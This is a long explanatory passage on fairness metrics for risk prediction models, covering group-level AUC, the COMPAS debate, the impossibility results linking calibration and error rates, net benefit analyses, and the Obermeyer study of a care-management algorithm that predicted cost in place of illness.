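With more than two groups, the number of xAUCs grows quickly. Three groups have nine within-group and cross-group figures, and ten groups have a hundred. In *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models*, Wang, Hong and colleagues (2026) propose a single figure for each group. Their **group-level AUC**, or gAUC, covers every pair of a case and a non-case in which at least one person belongs to the group:

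$$\text{gAUC}(m)=P(R_i>R_j\mid Y_i=1,\,Y_j=0,\,G_i=m\text{ or }G_j=m).$$

They define a similar measure, gCI, for data on when events happen. It is based on the **concordance index**, the chance that, of two people, the one who has the event earlier has the higher score. Because some people leave a study before having the event, researchers only use pairs in which one person had the event while the other was still under observation and event-free. For gCI, at least one of the two must again belong to the group.

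Wang and colleagues tested both measures on PREVENT, the American equations for cardiovascular risk, using the electronic health records of 166,088 patients with an average age of 54. During follow-up, 2,934 (1.8%) had a heart attack, a stroke or another event caused by narrowed arteries.

| Patients | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance | AUC within group | Group-level AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
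| Asian | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.785 | 0.710 |
| Black | 0.777 | 0.765 | 0.772 | 0.790 |
| White | 0.776 | 0.767 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.779 | 0.841 | 0.781 | 0.710 |
| Publicly insured | 0.683 | 0.630 | 0.676 | 0.825 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the group-level measures reveal differences that comparisons within groups miss. The group-level differences are larger, but the two measures, concordance and AUC, contradict each other. For Asian patients, group-level concordance is well above the within-group figure, while group-level AUC is well below it. The pattern is reversed for publicly insured patients, for whom PREVENT performs worst by group-level concordance and best by group-level AUC. Wang and colleagues describe the two patterns as "related but not identical" and don't explain the reversal.

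The reversal is hard to reconcile with the published definitions. So few patients had an event that nearly every pair in either measure consists of a case and a non-case. Within each group in the table, concordance and AUC differ by less than 0.02. The group-level versions should therefore also be close, but they differ by 0.13 for Asian patients and by almost 0.20 for publicly insured patients.

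A likely explanation is that each calculation used only one side of the pairs. The group-level AUCs look like the chance that a case from the group outranks a non-case from anywhere. The group-level concordance figures look like the chance that a case from anywhere outranks a longer-surviving member of the group. The published results can't confirm this, but the hospital's corrected scores produce the same pattern:

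| Pairs included | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| The case belongs to the group | 0.577 | 0.831 |
| The healthy person belongs to the group | 0.827 | 0.640 |
| Either belongs to the group | 0.748 | 0.760 |

Group B has higher risks and higher scores, so its cases usually outrank healthy people outside the group, while cases outside the group outrank its healthy members less often. Its figures of 0.831 and 0.640 are close to the 0.825 and 0.630 for publicly insured patients. Many publicly insured Americans are over 65, and PREVENT gives older people higher scores. Asian and Hispanic patients would fit the pattern if their scores were lower than average.

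If this explanation is right, neither figure for publicly insured patients shows that PREVENT ranks them unusually well or badly against everyone else. Their low within-group AUC is a better reason for concern, although it could reflect a narrower range of ages. The figures for Asian patients also need careful interpretation. If PREVENT overestimated their risk, as it does in some Asian subgroups, correcting the scores would move them lower in the ranking and probably reduce their group-level AUC below 0.710, even though the scores would be more accurate.

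Wang and colleagues' definition has a different weakness. With only two groups, every cross-group pair counts towards both groups' figures, so comparing those figures can't show which group the model ranks too low. Groups A and F, for example, both have a group-level AUC of 0.656, although the model halves every risk in group F. Reporting the two sides separately would avoid this and still require only two figures per group. Kallus and Zhou did this for the recidivism data, and *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* uses a similar pair of measures that compares each group with all the others.

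### Who gets the places

Another approach is to look at the people selected instead of at pairs. Petersen and colleagues ask whether each group's share of the places matches its share of the cases:

$$P(G=g\mid\hat Y=1)=P(G=g\mid Y=1).$$

Two thirds of the hospital's cases are in group B, so by this standard group B should get two thirds of the places. The number of places can change, so Petersen and colleagues want the condition to hold at every threshold a hospital might use.

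A risk score can have equal calibration and equal discriminative ability across groups, and be fair in that sense, yet still give one group too few places for its share of the cases. In one example, two groups have correct scores and identical ROC curves, but one or the other gets far too few places, depending on the threshold. Each group's share of places can match its share of cases at every threshold in a range only if the groups' score distributions are proportional to each other over that range, and the distributions of true risk need not be proportional.

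To measure the problem, Petersen and colleagues divide a group's share of the places by its share of the cases, cap the result at 1, and average over thresholds drawn from the scores in the test data:

$$\text{EUR}(g)=E_{t}\left[\min\left(\frac{P(G=g\mid R\ge t)}{P(G=g\mid Y=1)},\,1\right)\right].$$

They call this the expected under-representation. The name is confusing because higher values are better, and a value of 1 means the group never gets less than its share. With the hospital's original scores, the value is 1 for group A and 0.75 for group B, because group B always gets half the places despite having two thirds of the cases. With the corrected scores, it is 0.86 for group A and 0.94 for group B. In this example, correcting the scores improves this measure but not the xAUC gap.

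Even so, the corrected scores do not meet the standard. If there were only 150 places, ranking by true risk would give all of them to members of group B with a risk of 80%, and would reach 120 cases. Giving group A a third of the places would reach only 100, since nobody in group A has a risk above 40%. Petersen and colleagues recognise this conflict. They argue that a hospital can derive a fair ranking from a risk score, but that this ranking is no longer a risk score, so they suggest giving decision makers both.

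If the places save lives, the extra 20 cases are a strong argument for ranking by risk alone, even though group A gets none of the 150 places. Petersen and colleagues add considerations that could make this seem more or less fair. A yes-or-no outcome doesn't show how ill people are, and one group's cases may be more severe. Some groups also have worse overall access to healthcare, and equal shares of one service could maintain or even worsen that disadvantage.

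The argument for better representation is stronger when a group loses places because the model has too little information about it. Petersen and colleagues' depression model, which ranked risk much better in some groups than in others, is a realistic example. They asked what would happen if health authorities used predictions like these to decide who gets limited mental health care. Their registry data covered people aged 15 or over between 2000 and 2018, and they compared groups defined by every combination of demographic attributes that had at least 2,000 people in the test set.

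Members of groups with higher AUCs tended to have more extreme scores, so they were more likely to rank near the top of the list than members of groups with lower AUCs, whose scores were closer to the average. Someone with depression could miss out on a place because the registry recorded little that predicts depression in people like them. Adjusting the ranking would give groups with lower AUCs more places, but the health authorities still wouldn't know which people in those groups to choose.

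### The case against cross-group measures

In their review of clinical fairness metrics, Matos and colleagues recommend comparing AUCs within groups. They call xAUC and several related measures "inadvisable to use" because these lack a clear motivation, enough implementation detail, or thorough clinical validation.

The complaint about motivation seems too harsh. When places are scarce, people from different groups compete for them, and a comparison within groups can't show who gets one. It would reveal no problem with group F. *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction* also warns that comparing groups' AUCs can mislead because it ignores how one group's cases rank against other groups' non-cases.

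The complaint about implementation is only partly justified. Calculating an xAUC takes a few lines of code, and Kallus and Zhou note that standard methods for computing AUC confidence intervals also work for the xAUC. But the contradictory results for PREVENT show that a small ambiguity about which pairs to count can reverse a conclusion.

*An Empirical Characterization* applies the measures to hospital data, covering 25 combinations of database, outcome and patient attribute. The data include admissions of almost 200,000 patients at Stanford and about eight million in an insurance database. Before the researchers tried to make the models fairer, the models generally had small calibration errors in each group but clear differences in cross-group ranking. For example, a model of readmission within 30 days had average calibration errors of less than one percentage point in every racial and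 ethnic group, but its AUC was 0.66 for Black patients and 0.71 for white patients. When the researchers trained models to satisfy other fairness criteria, cross-group ranking usually became less accurate. Sometimes the groups' figures moved closer together, as ranking improved for at least one group and worsened for others.

These results show that cross-group gaps are common in real models, including well-calibrated ones. The objection about validation remains, because none of the studies checked whether patients in a group with a worse figure received worse care. Since correct scores can also produce large gaps, it isn't obvious how large a gap should concern an auditor.

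An auditor who knows roughly how many places there will be can use a more direct method, which is to rank the people in the test data, award the places, and count how many places each group gets and how many of its cases the programme reaches. It also helps to check how often the last people to get a place fall ill. With 700 places and the original scores, those people all score 0.2, but 20% of them fall ill in group A and 40% in group B. If the hospital moves a place from group A to group B, the programme therefore reaches 0.2 more cases on average, and moving all 150 reaches the 30 cases that the original list missed.

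## Can one model pass every test, and what does forcing one cost?

Correcting group B's scores helps the hospital reach more cases, but the model then no longer meets equal opportunity. At the threshold of 0.3, the figures are:

| | Group A | Group B, original scores | Group B, corrected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 200 | 200 | 500 |
| True positive rate | 42.1% | 42.1% | 73.7% |
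| False positive rate | 14.8% | 6.5% | 35.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 80% | 56% |
| O:E ratio | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The gap in false positive rates also grows from 8 points to 21, and group B now has the higher rate. Predictive parity fails too. A score of 0.4 now means the same risk in both groups, but 200 of group B's flagged members have a risk of 80%, which nobody in group A has, and they raise the average risk among those flagged in group B.

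The corrected scores are the best that the hospital's records allow. The developer could not make every row of the table match, even if an auditor asked for it.

### The COMPAS dispute

This conflict became widely known in 2016 through an argument about COMPAS, a tool that gives defendants scores from 1 to 10. Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. For ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request and matched them to criminal records. They counted any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and any new arrest within two years as reoffending.

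| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have a high risk score, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to have a low score. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

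Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, replied that defendants with high scores reoffended about equally often whatever their race, so the tool satisfied predictive parity. The company's own validation study had also found that COMPAS ranked risk about equally well for white and Black defendants, with concordance indexes of 0.69 and 0.67 respectively. Other critics of the ProPublica analysis checked calibration and found that a given score corresponded to about the same risk for both races.

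*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calculated the error rates at every possible cutoff and found large gaps even at cutoffs stricter than 5, the score some critics thought too low to count as high risk. A strict cutoff is also hard to reconcile with the estimates the paper cites, in which missing a future offender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as costly as a false alarm.

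According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the reporters' dataset included too many reoffenders, which inflated the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. This changes the predictive values considerably but hardly affects the false positive and false negative rates, or the argument based on them, because each rate is calculated only among people with the same outcome. If the error rates stayed the same, correcting the reoffending rate would lower the predictive value for all defendants from 61% to about 52%.

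### Why the rates can't all match

The two sides' figures are linked by simple arithmetic. Take a group of $n$ people with base rate $\pi$. The number of true positives is $n\pi\,\text{TPR}$, and the number of false positives is $n(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}$. Among flagged people, the ratio of false to true positives is $(1-\text{PPV})/\text{PPV}$. Therefore

$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}}=\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}},$$

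and rearranging gives Chouldechova's identity:

$$\text{FPR}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot\text{TPR}.$$

The identity holds for any set of yes-or-no predictions, whether they come from a computer or a judge. If two groups have the same predictive value and the same true positive rate, their false positive rates must be in proportion to $\pi/(1-\pi)$, the odds of the outcome in each group. When those odds differ, the false positive rates can be equal only if there are no false positives, in which case the predictive value is 1 and the false positive rate is zero in both groups.

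In the Broward County data, the odds of rearrest were 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants. If COMPAS had a predictive value of 60% and a true positive rate of 60% for both groups, its false positive rates would still be 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants, a gap of 16 points. ProPublica found a gap of 21 points, so most of it would have appeared in any tool of similar quality with equal predictive values and true positive rates for the two groups.

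The gap can be harmful even if it is unavoidable. Chouldechova considers a simple policy in which defendants with a high-risk label get longer sentences than those without one. If the label added ten months, then among people who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve 2.1 months more on average than white defendants, because a larger share of them have the label. She calls fairness a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one, and the example supports her, since these people would serve extra time they did nothing to deserve. The objection to the gap is weaker where a high score brings extra help, as it does for some offenders under federal supervision.

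### The same conflict in the scores themselves

Chouldechova's identity concerns decisions at a threshold. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* proves a similar result for scores, without any threshold. It considers three conditions:

- The scores are calibrated within each group.
- People without the outcome have the same average score in each group ("balance for the negative class").
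- People with the outcome have the same average score in each group ("balance for the positive class").

A model can satisfy all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

A short argument shows why. Suppose $n_r$ people in a group have the score $r$. If the scores are calibrated, $n_r(1-r)$ of them don't have the outcome, and their scores add up to $n_r(1-r)r$. The other $n_r r$ do have it, and their scores fall short of 1 by a total of $n_r r(1-r)$. These two totals are the same at every score, so they are also the same for the whole group. Writing $s_0$ for the average score of people without the outcome and $s_1$ for the average score of people with it,

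$$(1-\pi)\,s_0=\pi\,(1-s_1).$$

Two groups with the same $s_0$ and $s_1$ must also have the same base rate under the equation, unless prediction is perfect ($s_0 = 0$ and $s_1 = 1$).

With the hospital's corrected scores, healthy people average 0.17 in group A and 0.30 in group B, and people who fall ill average 0.26 in group A and 0.52 in group B. With the original scores, people who fall ill average 0.26 in both groups. The original model therefore met the third condition exactly, but only because it halved every risk in group B.

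Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions, but they don't guarantee it. The group whose members all score 0.19 has the same base rate as group A, yet group A's cases have a higher average score. The hospital could remove this difference and satisfy the theorem's conditions by giving everyone in group A a score of 0.19 too, but the model would then be useless because everyone in both groups would have the same score.

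No real model satisfies the conditions exactly, so the approximate version of the theorem matters more in practice. A model can come close to meeting all three only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The amount of conflict an auditor should expect therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are. Suppose a group with a base rate of 20% had the same average score among its cases as group A, whose base rate is 19%. For the scores to be calibrated, its healthy members would need to average 0.186, compared with 0.174 in group A, a difference few people would object to.

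### What the theorem doesn't rule out

The theorem's second and third conditions concern average scores, but decisions also depend on thresholds, which a hospital can choose separately. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out equal error rates for decisions based on a calibrated model, though people often think it does.

For example, the hospital could keep the corrected scores and the threshold of 0.3 for group A, but make offers in group B only above 0.5. The true positive rate would then be 42.1% in both groups, and the scores would still be perfectly calibrated. Group B's false positive rate would be 6.5%, compared with 14.8% in group A. To equalise the false positive rates too, the hospital could make offers in group B by lottery, to 86% of the people with a risk of 80% and 10% of everyone else. Equalized odds would then hold. The programme would reach the same 160 cases in group B as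 before the lottery, but make 92 needless offers there instead of 40.

Predictive parity would fail. The share of flagged people who fall ill would be 40% in group A and about 64% in group B. By Chouldechova's identity, these shares must differ when the groups have different base rates but the same error rates.

*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) studies whether a calibrated score can produce equal error rates when the decision maker applies one threshold to everybody. The hospital's example shows one way to do it. The developer runs the lottery inside the model, giving the 252 winners in group B a score of 0.64 and the other 748 people a score of 0.29. Each score matches how often the people who receive it fall ill. The hospital then applies its threshold of 0.3 to both groups, and equalized odds holds.

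A calibration curve for group B would look perfect, even though about 270 people with a 40% risk and 27 with an 80% risk now have a score of 0.29 and get no offer. The loss of information would show up in the AUC within the group, which falls from 0.742 to 0.636.

### Counting the cost with net benefit

Error rates don't show whether such an adjustment is worth making. **Net benefit** is one way to put both kinds of error on a single scale, using the weights that the threshold implies:

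$$\text{NB}=\frac1N\left(TP-\frac{t}{1-t}\,FP\right).$$

At the hospital's threshold, $t/(1-t)$ is 3/7, so seven needless offers cancel out three useful ones. Offering nobody a place has a net benefit of zero, so a negative value means that a group would be better off without the programme. Unlike the balanced error rate, net benefit uses weights that somebody chose and that are the same in every group.

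The table compares ways to run the programme using the corrected scores. Where a policy changes something for one group, the other group keeps the threshold of 0.3.

| Policy | TPR in A and B | FPR in A and B | Net benefit per 1,000 in A | Net benefit per 1,000 in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3 for both | 42% and 74% | 15% and 35% | 29 | 186 |
| Threshold of 0.5 for B | 42% and 42% | 15% and 6% | 29 | 143 |
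| Threshold of 0.15 for A | 74% and 74% | 44% and 35% | −14 | 186 |
| Lottery in B | 42% and 42% | 15% and 15% | 29 | 121 |

Every policy that equalises the true positive rates makes one group worse off and neither group better off. If the hospital lowers group A's threshold, it makes 360 needless offers to reach 140 cases. That is more than its own standard allows, and it leaves group A worse off than if there were no programme.

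*Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) made a similar calculation using data on 3,377 defendants in Broward County. It chose thresholds for each racial group that satisfied a fairness criterion, detained 30% of defendants and prevented as much violent crime as possible. With demographic parity, which requires detaining the same share of each group, 17% of the people detained were low-risk, meaning that a policy concerned only with public safety would have released them. Violent crime by released defendants was an estimated 9% higher than under that policy. These estimates depend on a model of each defendant's risk and on treating the prevention of violent crime as the only goal.

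### Keeping calibration and equalising one error rate

A developer whose model can't pass every test might settle for calibration and one error criterion. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) examines this compromise, measuring errors by average scores, as in the theorem, and assuming that the developer can't improve predictions for the group that the model serves worse. The developer can then meet both criteria only by making predictions worse for the other group.

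Their method does this at random. For a share $\alpha$ of the better-served group, the model ignores the person's record and reports the group's base rate. This preserves calibration. Suppose the developer wants cases to fall short of a score of 1 by the same average amount in both groups. Let $c_1$ be the shortfall in the worse-served group, $c_2$ the shortfall in the better-served group, and $\bar c_2$ the shortfall there if everyone's score were the base rate. The required share is

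$$\alpha=\frac{c_1-c_2}{\bar c_2-c_2}.$$

For the hospital, $c_1$ is 0.742 in group A and $c_2$ is 0.484 in group B. Ignoring every record in group B would raise the shortfall there only to 0.62, so equalizing the groups would require an $\alpha$ of 1.9, which is impossible because $\alpha$ is a share and cannot exceed 1. The base rates are too far apart for any calibrated score, including one produced by this method, to close the gap unless the hospital can predict illness in group A better.

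Pleiss and colleagues tried the method on three datasets:

- **Income.** They equalised the average shortfall for men and women who earned more than $50,000. This was possible, but it widened the gap in the other type of error and increased errors overall.
- **Heart disease.** In data on 906 adults, they compared middle-aged people with older people and counted a missed case as three times as bad as a false alarm. The weighted errors were already almost equal, so the adjustment cost very little.
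- **COMPAS.** They tried to equalise the average scores of defendants who didn't reoffend, and found it impossible. Matching the figure for Black defendants would have required scores for white defendants that were less informative than the group's base rate.

They also proved that adding a second, different error criterion brings back the original conflict, so only perfect prediction would satisfy both. They consider their own method hard to defend in health care or criminal justice, because it withholds useful information about randomly chosen people. The method is probably best understood as a measure of how many errors the criterion adds. No fairer-looking method can meet the criterion with fewer errors, so if that increase is unacceptable, the developer should drop the criterion or find better data on the group with the worse predictions.

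### Equalising errors during training

Developers can also build a fairness criterion into training. A model normally learns by minimising its prediction errors, and the developer adds a penalty for differences between groups, multiplied by a weight. A weight of zero leaves training unchanged, while larger weights reduce the differences between groups but make the model less accurate.

American guidelines on statins, which lower cholesterol, are a good test case because they set fixed thresholds. Doctors consider a statin for patients whose ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke is above 7.5%, and a high-intensity statin above 20%. In 2021, researchers pooled data on 25,619 people aged 40 to 79 from six heart studies and compared an ordinary model with two adjusted versions. They recalibrated one version separately for four groups defined by sex and by whether a person was Black. They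 trained the other with a penalty for violating equalized odds at the two thresholds.

The penalty brought the error rates closer together. At the 7.5% threshold, the standard deviation of the four false positive rates fell from 9.4 to 5.4 percentage points, while the AUC hardly changed (from 0.827 to 0.822). An auditor who checked only the AUC and equalized odds would have approved the model, even though its scores were no longer the accurate risk estimates that the guidelines assume. A score of 7.5% corresponded to an actual risk of about 4%, and a score of 20% to about 44% (95% confidence interval from 33% to 54%). Doctors who followed the guidelines would have considered statins for many people at low risk, and reserved the strongest treatment for people at more than twice the intended risk.

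Recalibration had mixed results. At 7.5%, it cut the average error in the scores from 1.2 percentage points to 0.1, but it nearly doubled the spread of false negative rates, from 2.0 to 3.8 points. At 20%, it made the scores less accurate for some groups. For Black men, an overestimate of 3.3 points became an underestimate of 7.1 points, although the confidence interval included zero. The recalibration sample contained only 2,562 people, few of them at high risk, so these results are also a reason for caution about recalibrating on small samples.

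In *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness* (2022), Pfohl, Xu and colleagues asked whether patients would benefit. They used 2007 to 2019 records from an American insurance database, covering people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease or statin prescriptions. They estimated that a moderate-intensity statin lowers a person's ten-year risk by 27.5%, and used this estimate to calculate each group's net benefit at the guideline thresholds.

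Pfohl and colleagues trained one set of models to predict well in every group. They trained some separately on each group, penalized others for differences in AUC or prediction error between groups, and optimized others for whichever group had the worst results. None consistently gave more net benefit than an ordinary model trained on everyone. A few did slightly better in particular groups, but because they were better calibrated. After the researchers moved each model's threshold to the score where the observed risk was 7.5% or 20%, no alternative beat the ordinary model in any group.

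Another set of models was trained with a penalty for violating equalized odds. A small penalty did little harm and improved calibration, because the ordinary model had slightly overestimated risk. A large penalty made the error rates equal but reduced net benefit in every racial and ethnic group. It pushed the scores toward the average risk, so they were too high for people at low risk and too low for people at high risk. Most of the harm came from applying the guideline thresholds to these distorted scores, and adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the lost benefit. But the adjustment made the error rates unequal again, so the groups gained nothing from the large penalty.

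Zhang and colleagues found similar results with chest X-rays in 2022. They compared ordinary training with nine other methods on two large public datasets, and checked the results by race and ethnicity, sex and age. Four of the methods aimed for equalized odds, and three aimed to improve results for the worst-served group. For the main task, identifying X-rays with no abnormality, they examined three of the equalized-odds methods closely. All three could close the gaps in true and false positive rates, but only with a heavy penalty, which lowered the AUC and worsened calibration in every group. No measure improved for any group without another getting worse.

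The methods that focused on the worst-served group didn't beat the much simpler method of showing the model equal numbers of images from each group during training. Zhang and colleagues still prefer to aim at helping the worst-served group, because a developer who succeeds can always equalise the groups later by making predictions worse for the others. It is harder to start with equal but poor predictions and make them good.

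These results are consistent, but the research teams overlap. Stephen Pfohl worked on both the insurance study and the X-ray study, which used similar penalties. Although the results don't show that every possible constraint would fail, they make it hard to assume that equalizing error rates makes a model better for the group that had higher rates.

### Comparing net benefit between groups

Net benefit works well for comparing policies within a group, but comparing it between groups is misleading because a model has more opportunities to help where more people would fall ill. With the corrected scores, net benefit is 186 per 1,000 in group B and only 29 in group A. This doesn't mean group B is better off, since twice as many of its members would fall ill without the programme.

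Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, correct this by including how healthy each group is to begin with:

$$\text{sNB}=1-\pi+\lambda\,\text{NB}.$$

Here $1-\pi$ is the share of people who stay healthy without treatment, and $\lambda$ measures how well the treatment works, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (it prevents every case among those treated). A **subgroup net benefit** of 1 means that nobody in the group suffers the outcome.

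Suppose the hospital's programme prevents half the illness among the people it reaches, so $\lambda$ is 0.5. Per 1,000 people, the results are:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 810 | 620 | 190 |
| Original scores | 824 | 691 | 133 |
| Corrected scores | 824 | 713 | 111 |

Correcting the scores narrows the gap in health between the groups but opens a 32-point gap in true positive rates. An auditor could therefore see the correction as progress or as discrimination, depending on which measure they use.

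Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues tested the measure on UK Biobank, a large British health study. They built models to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within five years, using data on 477,558 people aged 40 to 70. They assumed that doctors would refer anyone with a risk of at least 15% to a programme that lowers the risk by 58%. Diabetes is several times as common in Britain's minority ethnic communities as in the rest of the population, so even a policy of helping nobody affects the groups differently. Their results, per 10,000 people, were:

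| | No programme | Model that includes ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The gap between white and Asian people shrank by 48 per 10,000 (95% confidence interval from 32 to 66), and every group gained. A model without ethnicity underestimated Asian people's risk and reduced their benefit by 32 per 10,000, more than half of what they stood to gain.

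The gap alone would be a poor guide here too. Referring a random 5% of people would narrow it by 25 per 10,000, but only by harming both groups with needless referrals. An auditor should therefore look at each group's gain before the difference between them. The size of the gains also depends on the programme working equally well for everyone, which the analysis assumed but didn't test.

### When a constraint may be justified

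The case against constraints depends on the hospital being able to make every offer it thinks worthwhile. With too few places, it can't use its preferred threshold, and giving more to one group means giving less to another. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues examined this with a lung cancer screening model. It normally flags people whose six-year risk is at least 1.5%, who make up a little under 5% of the population. If there were only enough scans for 3%, a lower threshold for people in the most deprived fifth of areas could raise that group's net benefit by up to 4.2 per 10,000, while reducing net benefit across the whole population by at most 0.8 per 10,000. These differences are small, but a health service that wants to reduce inequality might reasonably consider the trade-off worthwhile.

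The argument for a single threshold also assumes that an offer does as much good and as much harm in every group. Suppose the programme worked only half as well in group B. The break-even threshold for that group would rise from 0.3 to 0.46, and the hospital would make offers only to people in group B with a risk of 80%. The true positive rates would then both be 42.1%, so a policy that seemed to give up benefit for the sake of equal opportunity would be the right one. Evidence about the treatment would justify the different thresholds, and the equal error rates would be a coincidence. Pfohl and colleagues accept that thresholds may also need to reflect the preferences of different groups or individual patients.

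Net benefit can also miss a group's disadvantage, because it compares policies that use the model's existing scores and doesn't count what the hospital could have achieved with better scores. For the group whose members all score 0.19, no threshold would do better than making no offers. An equal opportunity audit would draw attention to that group, but it would be a mistake to close the gap by making predictions worse for everyone else.

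It also matters who is harmed. A hospital can weigh a needless place on a prevention programme against a missed illness because both affect its patients' health. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended harms that person for the benefit of others, so a court may reasonably accept some loss of public safety to share that harm more equally.

Finally, the analyses assume that the recorded outcomes are equally accurate for every group. If doctors miss an illness more often in one group, a model can be calibrated to the records and still underestimate that group's true risk, and net benefit calculated from the same records will not reflect that harm. Pfohl and colleagues exclude this situation from their conclusions. Zhang and colleagues found such unequal accuracy when a radiologist checked 1,200 reports that software had labelled as showing no abnormality. The label was correct for only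 64.1% of the reports, and it was least reliable for the oldest patients, for whom the models also performed worst.

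## When is a calibrated model still unfair?

A model can be calibrated in every group and still be unfair, because the recorded outcomes may be wrong or the model may give the same score to people who should have different scores.

### When the records are wrong

The hospital's original scores for group B were visibly too low because the records showed twice as many cases as the model predicted. Suppose that doctors diagnose only half of the illness in group B, perhaps because its members find it harder to get appointments. The records then show 50, 60 and 80 cases at the three scores, as in group A. Group B's calibration curve lies on the diagonal, its AUC is 0.685, its error rates match group A's, and the gap in cross-group ranking is zero. Every measure is equal for the two groups, although group B's true risks are twice as high as its scores.

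If the developer discovered the true risks and corrected the scores, an audit based on these records would count the correction as a mistake:

| Group B | O:E ratio, true illness | O:E ratio, records | Net benefit per 1,000, true illness | Net benefit per 1,000, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 143 | 29 |
| Corrected scores | 1 | 0.5 | 186 | −14 |

Judged by the records, the corrected model predicts twice as many cases as occur and leaves group B worse off than it would be with no programme.

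Let $q_g$ be the share of group $g$'s true cases that reach the records, and suppose it is the same at every score. If the scores are calibrated to the records, then

$$P(\text{truly ill}\mid R=r,G=g)=\frac{r}{q_g}.$$

An auditor can't work out $q_g$ from scores and records alone, and those are all that the usual fairness measures use.

### An algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra appointments and dedicated nurses. Places are expensive, so health systems use algorithms to help choose who gets them. These algorithms score about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

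Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined one widely used algorithm in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. They had its scores, inputs and target outcome for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients scoring above the 97th percentile for its programme, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

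The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict the cost of a patient's care in the next year. It was well calibrated for cost. At the median score, the next year's care cost $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for white patients. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. An auditor who compared the scores with actual costs would have found little wrong.

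Obermeyer and colleagues then compared the health of patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients averaged 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia among Black patients.

This happened because care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poverty can still make care hard to reach, and research has linked mistrust and doctors' attitudes to lower use of care by Black patients. An algorithm that predicts costs accurately will therefore underestimate how ill Black patients are.

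To estimate the effect on places, the researchers simulated replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This simulation relies on patients' actual health, which no algorithm knows in advance. A more realistic test is to retrain a model on a different outcome, and the researchers did this with three:

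| Outcome the model predicts | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those selected, from 14.1% to 26.7%. The selected patients accounted for a smaller share of costs but a larger share of illness.

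Doctors did little to correct the problem. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that chose patients at random from those with similar scores.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When it worked with the researchers to predict an index of health and cost instead of cost alone, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

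### Checking scores against a second outcome

Matos and colleagues argue that auditors should use outcome-based measures only if they accept the recorded outcomes as fair. Otherwise, measures that ignore outcomes may be more appropriate, such as demographic parity, which compares how often the model flags each group. But demographic parity would have been misleading for the care management algorithm. Black patients made up about 12% of the sample and 17.7% of those selected automatically, so they were roughly 1.6 times as likely as white patients to get a place, and an auditor might have concluded that the algorithm favoured them.

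A better check is the one that exposed the algorithm, which was to compare groups on a second outcome at the same score. If $W$ is that outcome, the auditor tests whether

$$E[W\mid R=r,G=a]=E[W\mid R=r,G=b]$$

at each score $r$. The score doesn't have to be a prediction of $W$, or even use the same units. In the hospital's case, $W$ could be a blood test result, an emergency admission or death. If group B's members had worse blood tests than group A's at every score, the auditor would have reason to suspect missed diagnoses.

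The second outcome should have different sources of error from the first. A count of chronic conditions only partly improves on cost, because a doctor still has to diagnose each condition. If doctors underdiagnose Black patients, the true gap in illness is larger than the measured one. Laboratory results don't depend on a diagnosis, but they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

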